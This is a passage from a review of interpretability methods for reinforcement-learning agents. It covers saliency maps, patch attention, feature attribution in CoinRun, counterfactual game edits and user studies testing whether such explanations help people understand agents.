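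Much of the agreement may also come from people and agents both favouring the same general area of the screen. A stricter measure tests whether a map can distinguish points where people looked in one frame from points where they looked in other frames. In the driving game Enduro, the coarse version scored 1.59 on the first measure, the best of any model, but only 0.53 on the stricter one, where chance is 0.5.

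*FoAViS* (2026) describes a vision system that learns where to look without examples of human gaze. The system reproduces some statistics of human eye movements but not others. Even a map that resembles human gaze can be wrong about the agent, which may play the game differently from a person.

#### The effect of the reward

An agent's attention depends on what it learned to pursue or avoid. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares simulated driving agents trained with different rewards. One agent's reward included a penalty for coming close to a collision. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, it gave other road users more attention than an agent with a minimal reward did, by 151% on average, even when no collision was near.

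A comparison like this can reveal a difference between two agents' rewards. But the extra attention went to cars that the agent was supposed to avoid, so a bright car on a single map would not show whether the agent was seeking or avoiding it. A highlighted skull in Montezuma's Revenge is ambiguous in the same way.

### Patch selection in robots and cars

Recent systems have moved patch selection from games to robots, where it can improve performance considerably. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, built a module called Seeker that learns where to look by predicting the actions in human demonstrations. It divides a camera image into 196 patches and keeps the smallest set that holds 80% of the attention. It then crops the image to a box around those patches. A separate policy learns to control the robot from the cropped images.

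With 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the best alternative that the researchers tested with the same kind of policy. On a real robot with unfamiliar lighting or backgrounds, the figures were 60% and 20%. The real robot did much better than the CarRacing agent, which failed with new backgrounds, but the robot's policy had trained on images with altered backgrounds.

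Seeker's policy receives the contents of the crop as well as its location, so it can distinguish a cup from a spoon in the same place. But the crop is a less complete record of the policy's input than the ten squares are in CarRacing, because Seeker's policy also receives the whole image from a second camera on the robot's wrist. The attention map comes from a separate network that learned to predict actions, so it shows what was useful to that network, not necessarily to the policy that moves the robot.

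*Look, Focus, Act* (2025) uses human gaze to teach a robot where to look. The robot's vision network processes patches concentrated around a predicted gaze point, which cuts its computation by 94%.

Other designs make the patches harder to interpret. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports faster learning with an attention layer that combines all the patches into a summary before the policy acts. The entries in that summary do not correspond to places on the screen, so a researcher could not draw them as squares.

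Mixing can also happen before selection. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, trained a driving policy on patch features from a large pretrained vision network. At every frame, they kept a random half of the features and set the rest to zero. In unfamiliar seasons, weather and surroundings, the policy scored 90.4%, compared with 84.2% for an earlier method that used all the features. (The score measures how long the car drives without a failure.)

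The policy could work with only half of the patches because the vision network had already exchanged information among all of them. Squares drawn over the kept patches would look much like those of the CarRacing agent, but these patches were chosen at random, and each feature also carries information about parts of the road outside its square.

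## Measuring which parts of a frame change the decision

One way to measure how much an agent's next action depends on part of a frame is to distort that part, run the network again and see how much its outputs change. This is more direct than looking at activations or attention weights, which don't measure that dependence. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to game-playing agents and showed the results as saliency maps, heatmaps of how much each part of the input affects a chosen output.

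Saulières calls explanations like this post-hoc, because researchers produce them after training. The method also works on ordinary agents without subgoals or built-in attention.

### Blurring one spot at a time

The agents receive a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step and keep a memory of earlier frames. To test the spot at coordinates (*i*, *j*), the program replaces the current frame *I*<sub>t</sub> with

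$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

Here *A*(*I*<sub>t</sub>) is a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask *M*(*i*, *j*) has values between 0 and 1 that peak at the chosen spot and fall off in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The new frame is blurred around the spot and almost unchanged elsewhere. A blur over the ball in Pong mostly makes the ball's position less certain. A grey square would be simpler, but it would add edges and a colour of its own.

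The score for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

where π<sub>u</sub> is the list of the policy's raw outputs, one per action, before the network turns them into probabilities. *I*<sub>1:t</sub> stands for all the frames so far, and *I*′<sub>1:t</sub> for the same frames with only the latest one blurred. The score for the value estimate *V* has the same form:

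$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

Suppose an agent can move left or right, and its raw outputs are 1 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. Blurring the ball changes the outputs to 1.5 and 1, so the agent now favours left. The policy score for that spot is ½ × (0.5² + 1²) = 0.625. If the same blur lowers the value estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, the value score is only 0.02. If blurring the points display instead changes the raw outputs only to 1.1 and 2.1 but lowers the value estimate from 0.8 to 0.2, the policy score is 0.01 and the value score is 0.18.

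The policy formula can give a high score to a region that has no effect on the agent's behavior. Suppose blurring some bricks in this example lowers both raw outputs by 2, to −1 and 0. The score is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4, more than six times the score for the ball. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs, so they are still 27% and 73%, and the agent behaves as before. Greydanus and colleagues used raw outputs because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

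They tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurred copies of each frame. They then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the game frame and added it to the frame's blue channel for the policy or its red channel for the value estimate.

#### Why the two maps differ

The value estimate does not choose the action, so something on the screen can affect one output and not the other. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a particular alien as the agent began to aim at it. The value map highlighted the alien later, when the shot was about to earn points. A single combined map would not show whether an alien was bright because it affected the agent's aim or because it affected the predicted score. (From the value maps in Breakout, the researchers also inferred that the agent switches into a mode of tunnelling through the bricks, a reading that others later tested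 by changing the game.)

The Pong maps changed their explanation of how the agent won. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the policy map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were completely predictable.

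That may be right, but the dark ball is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method blurs only the current frame and the agent's memory still contains information from earlier ones. If the agent had predicted the ball's path ten frames earlier, it could follow the same plan with the ball blurred, even though the plan depended on the ball. Blurring the ball in many consecutive frames would be a better test.

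Greydanus and colleagues began to study the agent's memory by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were sensitive to the corridors but not to the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

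#### Gradient maps

An older kind of saliency map uses gradients. For each pixel, it shows how steeply the output would rise or fall if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, which takes much less computation than running the network on 256 blurred frames.

The drawback is that single pixels do not change by tiny amounts in a real game. A network can be very sensitive to changes that never occur, and the resulting maps are often speckled and hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues note that their score approximates the gradient in one direction, from the original frame towards the frame with one spot blurred, and suggest that this is why their maps look clearer. A clearer map could still be wrong, so they also tested the method on agents for which they already knew which parts of the frame mattered.

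### Agents with a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues added a row of hint pixels to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels indicated which action an expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent could do this by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels were random.

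After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as the human reference, and the researchers could not distinguish the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. They highlighted the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and relevant parts of the game for the control agents.

This is good evidence that the method can find something a network depends on heavily. But the test was easy, because the hint was always in the same place and blurring it would destroy most of its information. A network that combined weak cues from many parts of the screen would be much harder to diagnose.

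The researchers then surveyed 31 students. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one with useful hints and one control, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they chose the agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that read the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
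| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 18 of the 31 students picked the sounder agent, up from 11. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, and with them the same percentage correctly chose the hint pixels. But everyone saw the videos in the same order, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could have come from watching a second time.

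### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that maps like these highlight too much because they count effects on every action. Its example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap a black rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. The white queen plays no part in the move, but removing the queen makes White's position much worse, so the older methods highlight it. One of these methods also highlights a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive.

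Their method, SARFA, uses *Q*(*s*, *a*), the program's estimate of how well things will turn out if it makes move *a* in position *s*. It first converts the estimates into shares that add up to 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the chosen move, *â*, and *b* stands for each legal move in turn. The program then removes a piece and recalculates the share, and Δ*p* is the fall. If the removal worsens every move equally, Δ*p* is zero.

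The method then checks how much the removal affects the other moves relative to one another. It calculates their shares with the chosen move left out, before and after the removal, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The final score combines both parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

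*S* is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, so it is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the program has three legal moves, with values of 2, 1 and 1, and chooses the first. The table shows made-up results of removing each of three pieces, with scores from SARFA and from the squared-change formula of Greydanus and colleagues, applied here to the move values.

| Piece removed | New values | Share of chosen move | Squared-change score | SARFA score |
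|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −2 | 58% → 58% | 13.5 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 58% → 16% | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 58% → 24% | 2 | 0.46 |

The squared-change formula ranks the queen far above the knight, even though the knight makes the move work. SARFA ranks the knight first and gives the queen a score of zero. It is less effective at lowering the pawn's score. The pawn would have scored 0.50 without the check on the other moves, so the check makes little difference in this example.

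To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of moderate strength. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with a SARFA map. They did worse with two other kinds of map, apparently because these highlighted the wrong things. They solved 40.8% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with maps from a method that scores the fall in the chosen move's value. Maps of the last kind also made the players slower, although Puri and colleagues describe them as marginally better than no map.

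Three expert players also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA agreed with them better than the other methods did. Both tests show that the maps highlight what a good player would consider important, but Stockfish might have arrived at the same move in another way.

SARFA also shares some limitations with most methods of this kind. It removes pieces from the board, so it cannot show that an empty square matters. It also removes them one at a time. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, so both will look unimportant even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

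### Scrambling what the network learned

If a saliency map shows what an agent has learned to use, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applies this randomisation test, which others had developed for image classifiers, to five saliency methods, using DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout.

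1. Make a saliency map of a frame for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the output layer with random numbers, and make a new map of the same frame.
3. Randomise the next layer back as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They repeated this for 1,000 frames from each game. Most of the methods passed, but the maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns the network's features into a value for each action. An agent with a random output layer would choose quite different actions, so a map that explains its choices should look quite different too.

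To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. It made little difference whether they blurred each spot or covered it with black. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' earlier criticism.

The formula suggests why the maps were similar before and after randomisation. In these networks, the output layer multiplies a list of features **h** by a table of weights *W*, so the score for a spot is ½‖*W*(**h** − **h**′)‖², where **h**′ is the list of features after blurring. If the weights are random and independent, with an average of zero, the expected score is proportional to ‖**h** − **h**′‖², which measures how much the blur changes the features, regardless of what they imply for any action. Given the similarity, the original maps were probably measuring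 much the same thing.

This is compatible with the planted-hint experiment. The agents that relied on the hint had presumably learned features that respond to it, and blurring the hint would disturb those features.

#### Uncovering the frame

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlight the right pixels. They covered the whole frame and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly. They measured the speed of recovery by the area under the curve.

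They measured the value of the chosen action, which is high whenever the agent is doing well, and the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average over all actions. The advantage is closer to the reason for choosing the action. They covered parts of the frame in two ways, with black and with random noise.

No method did well on all four combinations. SARFA was generally best for the advantage. With a black covering in Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 1.70, compared with 0.15 for the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 0.06 for a random map. A simple method that covers small squares of the frame gave the best results for the value of the action. The on-screen score in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, helps to predict how well the game is going, but the agent does not need it to choose a direction. Most of the methods often highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers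 looked at did.

The choice of covering mattered just as much. When the simple method used black squares, its maps of Ms. Pac-Man scored 3.08 in the test with a black covering and 0.54 in the test with noise. With grey squares, the scores were 0.32 and 2.98. A random map scored 0.53 and 0.85, so each version was worse than random in one test. In a mostly black game, a black square removes an object and a grey one adds something new, and the network may respond very differently to these changes. Huber and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to learn from a map before choosing a method. They also warn against adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable, since this can produce convincing but wrong maps.

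### Tracing the value estimate to hidden features

A bright spot on these maps doesn't show what the network detected there, or whether that raised or lowered the value estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) investigates both questions for an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent's value estimate is roughly the probability that it will reach the coin at the end of the level.

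They divided this estimate among the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution} = A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

*A*(*x*) is the list of activations in that layer for frame *x*, and *F* is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a value estimate. The formula scales all the activations from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the estimate along the way. The attributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero.

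An ordinary gradient can miss an effect that has reached its limit. Suppose the value estimate rises one-for-one with a single activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is now 4, the gradient is zero and the activation seems irrelevant. Along the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest, so its average is ¼. Multiplying this average by the change in activation gives an attribution of 4 × ¼ = 1, which is the correct contribution.

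Hilton and colleagues then grouped the feature maps by how they contributed to the value estimate. To label each group, they looked at the pieces of game frames that activated it most. Some groups responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and others to enemies moving left. They drew each group's contributions over the frame in a different colour, with separate pictures for positive and negative contributions.

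These pictures could reveal mistakes in what the network detected. At one point, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching player activated the buzzsaw feature. A map of the pixels alone would have shown a bright spot in each case, but not why it was there.

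#### Removing a feature

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues set the next layer's weights for one feature map almost to zero, so that later layers could no longer use that feature. If the labels were right, an agent without the buzzsaw feature should run into buzzsaws more often but otherwise play as before. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
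|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The effects were large and specific. The rise was smaller for enemies moving right, which may be because enemies can change direction. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because the researchers predicted how the behaviour would change and then tested the prediction by changing the network.

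The edit removed only part of what the agent had learned about buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature had less than half that effect. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the pictures did not show.

#### A coin that counts as good news

The coin usually made a positive contribution, but that doesn't by itself show that the agent wanted it. Hilton and colleagues explain that the sign of a contribution can mislead because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the sight of the end should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same in every normal level, but the wall's contribution would appear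 positive in one picture and negative in the other.

The agent's behaviour shows how wrong a viewer could be about what motivates it. When Langosco and colleagues ran this same network in levels with the coin in other places, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, as their own agent did.

Hilton and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret when the agent had trained on many different levels. Two of them rated the features of networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they considered 20% of the features interpretable at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000. The ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, so the researchers treat the figures as illustrative. If the pattern holds more widely, the feature maps of an agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge would probably be hard to label, because the layout of the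 rooms never changes.

### Following the maps through training

Greydanus and colleagues had compared a few saliency maps from different stages of training by eye. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such comparisons quantitative. They labelled the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and added up the saliency within each object. They then averaged these totals over 50 frames to get a profile of how the agent's attention was distributed. They used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the profile had to come from the network.

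Their main maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output among the neurons in the previous layer, according to how much each contributed, and repeats the division until it reaches the pixels.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention later rose again to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

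Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to test whether this difference mattered. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the game score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

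This seems to be partly because DQN and QR-DQN store past steps and train on them repeatedly. When the researchers had DQN store fewer steps, its agents focused less on the bricks and performed better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

#### Two balls

A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In the other, the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. The researchers trained 50 agents on each variant. The agents attended more to the first ball in the first variant and more to the second ball in the second variant.

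They then put 20 agents from each variant through 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Those from the first variant still paid some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went for it. The maps matched what the agents pursued, but the trials were needed to establish this, because an agent might have attended to the second ball just to avoid confusing it with the first.

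#### How far the profiles depend on the method

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with two kinds of gradient map and a version of the blurring method, and found the same overall patterns but different amounts. In the Pong experiment, all three methods assigned more than 60% of the saliency to the background, while relevance propagation concentrated more on the objects. An object's size also affected its share. Doubling the size of the ball increased its share even in an untrained network, so comparing the same object across agents is safer than comparing different objects within one agent.

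The experiment with a simulated human arm is less convincing. The agent had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. If the buttons never moved, it could find them from the position of its arm, without using the part of the image that showed them. Agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons, which suggests that the others had relied on the fixed layout. But the difference was not statistically conclusive when measured with gradient maps. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the comparison may partly reflect how well the agents had learned the task.

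## Testing the readings by changing the game

Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout to check whether a pattern in their saliency maps mattered to how the agents played. Such checks have been rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps and found that 11 of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also explained its behaviour. Only three (7%) came with any further experiment.

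Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including their readings of the Pong maps and the "tunnelling mode" in Breakout. Some of the others attributed moods to the agent. In the driving game Enduro, an agent's map shifted from the other cars to the counter when the agent had 13 cars left to pass, and the researchers wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another claimed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what experiment could disprove this claim.

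One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. The researchers put an extra pellet right beside a route from training, and the agent went past without eating it. (The list does not include the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest, so 7% may slightly understate how much testing there was.)

### Turning a reading into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

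$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

*X* is a set of things on the screen, *R* is something the network has learned to compute from the pixels, and *B* is a pattern of behaviour over many frames. In Breakout, for example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which makes it hit the ball towards the tunnel.

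Writing the claim out makes it obvious that the viewer has supplied *R*. The map shows *X* and the game shows *B*, but neither shows what connects them. In CarRacing, where the patch-selecting agent crossed to a fake lane, the mistake would have been in *R*, because the agent had learned a visual pattern rather than which lane was real.

To test a claim, a researcher changes the game in a way that should make no difference if *R* is right. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient after the researcher moves it slightly left.

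Atrey and colleagues call blurring the ball a distortion, because it changes the pixels but not the state of the game. The game could never draw a half-blurred ball, so the network may respond to it in ways that are irrelevant to normal play. Moving the bricks changes the state of the game, and the game then draws an ordinary frame. If the tunnel is still a tunnel afterwards, the change is "semantics-preserving". A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters the thing under study as well, as might happen if a researcher teleported the player to another part of the maze.

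Ordinary Atari games don't give researchers this much control, so Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which they could set the state directly. They trained agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, maps from the blurring method, and object maps, which measure the effect of hiding one object at a time. They measured an object's saliency by averaging the map's values inside a box around it.

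### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player can dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it to hit the top layers. The maps often highlight the area around the tunnel once it is there, so people have thought agents aim at it.

The tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. Neither change reproduced the original saliency pattern around the tunnel.

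This is strong evidence against a general tunnel detector, since the saliency depended so much on where the tunnel was. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in the altered frames, not where the agent then sent the ball. They conclude only that the claim does not hold for all possible tunnels, and the agent may well aim at the one place where it usually digs. They could have tested this by letting the agent play on from the altered frames and counting the shots that went into the tunnel.

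### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves through a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps almost always highlighted the player, as one would expect. More surprisingly, they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly.

Changing the score display doesn't change the reward, so a viewer who says that the agent cares about its score may be wrong. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead be using the number to look up its next move, because Amidar is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point on a familiar route. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide it around the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

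They altered the display in four ways without touching the rest of the game:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game.

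To quantify this, Atrey and colleagues compared how far the reward and the saliency each departed from the original run. For the object maps, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Squaring the largest figure gives 0.075, so the change in saliency accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward. They write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but in their detailed results only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant, with a p-value of 0.20. Even these weak correlations may be partly an artefact, because after an agent died they held its reward constant and set the saliency to zero.

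The map correctly indicated that the agent depended on the displayed score, which few people would have thought to check without the bright spot. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death, so it could not show what the agent was using the score for. The lookup-table explanation also remains unproven, since a strange score on the screen could make an agent play worse for other reasons.

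### Near and distant enemies

In the last case, Atrey and colleagues watched the maps, and enemies in Amidar seemed to them to become more salient as they approached the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoids them.

They first checked the impression against 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In the object maps, three of the five enemies showed no significant relationship between distance and saliency. One was somewhat more salient when it was close, and another when it was far away. They then moved the salient enemies closer to or farther from the player at each step, and distance had no significant effect on the saliency of any of them.

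The researchers report no correlation for the blurring method either, but in ordinary play all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were close, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed the effect, at −0.13. So the original impression had some basis in these maps, but distance was mostly not the cause. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near, such as the player being in a particular part of the board, could have raised the saliency.

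These results refute the claim that saliency tracks how close an enemy is. They don't show that the agent was bad at avoiding enemies, because nobody measured that.

### A tool for forming hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools, not explanatory ones. They would use a map to form a hypothesis, then test it some other way. This seems right, and the Amidar score is a good example of a question that came from looking at a map but could not be answered with one. Their evidence is narrow, though, because it covers two games and one training method. They also warn that repeated changes would work less well on agents with memory, which can carry the effect of one change into the next test.

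The same template works for the clouds in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent does have memory. The claim would be that the path to the key is bright because the chosen feature map has learned to respond to the way to the key, and that this response makes the explorer walk there. A researcher could move the key to the other side of the room before the game starts. If the cloud stayed where it was, the map would be responding to something else on the old path.

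#### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where saliency maps highlighted all the right objects and still misled people. The maps, made for agents trained on Pong with PPO, highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be following the whole game. But the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and the agents had learned to use that paddle to estimate the ball's height. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse.

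Blüml and colleagues made such changes by overwriting values in the game's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Most of their changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone, because an agent may fail at a harder game just because it is harder. In Freeway, for example, they stopped all the cars that the player has to dodge. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind did substantially worse overall than in the original games. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and people adapted far better than the agents.

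A lower score shows that the agent depended on something the researchers changed, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. In Pong, the agents had found an odd way of locating the ball, but they were presumably still returning it to win points.

### What people learn from the pictures

People could be misled by an accurate saliency map or helped by a flawed one. The 31 students who compared two Breakout agents were better at identifying the one that relied on planted hints after they had seen saliency maps. But recognising that an agent relies on the wrong cue is easier than working out what motivates it.

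An early experiment found no such benefit. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, showed people either object saliency maps or plain screenshots from a Pac-Man game and asked them to predict what the agent would do. The maps and screenshots were equally helpful, even though people understood the maps well enough to match them to the right game scenes.

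#### Bars for each kind of reward

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with a picture that deals with reward directly. It relies on reward decomposition, in which the designers split the reward into types and the agent learns a separate estimate for each. The estimates add up to *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of action *a* in situation *s*:

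$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

*Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the part of an action's value that comes from reward type *c*. The agent takes the action whose parts have the highest total. Each part can appear as a bar.

Suppose attacking one corner of the map is expected to earn 80 points for destroying an enemy fort and −35 for damaging a town, while attacking another corner is expected to earn 50 for the fort and 0 for the town. The totals are 45 and 50, so the agent attacks the second corner. The bars show that it would have attacked the first corner if not for the harm to the town.

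The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. The game had six types of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. The 124 participants were mostly students with no training in AI, and each saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At 14 decision points, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with the explanation if they were given one. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, which the researchers scored.

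People who saw both kinds of picture wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw only one kind did not do significantly better than those who saw neither. The researchers also compared everyone who had seen the bars, with or without maps, with everyone who hadn't, and found that the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

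The bars also helped people notice things about the agent's goals. Of the 46 people who wrote that it tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. So had all eight who noticed that it was "paranoid", expecting penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies. It had learned to expect these penalties while still making some moves at random, some of which did hit its own side. The maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who noticed this had seen maps.

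Part of this advantage probably comes from the test itself. People earned a large share of the marks for saying that the agent maximises its score, which the bars show almost directly. The tutorial also described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have encouraged people to read them as human attention.

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best-performing group varied from one decision to the next. On three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some of its members complained of too much information.

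#### Identifying an agent's priorities

A stricter test is to train agents with different rewards and ask people to tell them apart. Huber, Weitz and colleagues did this with three Ms. Pac-Man agents in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021). One trained on the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched short clips, some overlaid with saliency maps. The clips were chosen either at random or because the agent's choice of action mattered a great deal at that moment.

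Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to how well people identified the objects that mattered to each agent, described its strategy or picked the better player. Choosing better clips helped more. Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers, and one did not believe that "the green highlighting was useful or relevant". There was slight evidence that combining maps with well-chosen clips improved the written descriptions. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps helped people see what the agent attended to, and that the clips helped them see what it was trying to achieve.

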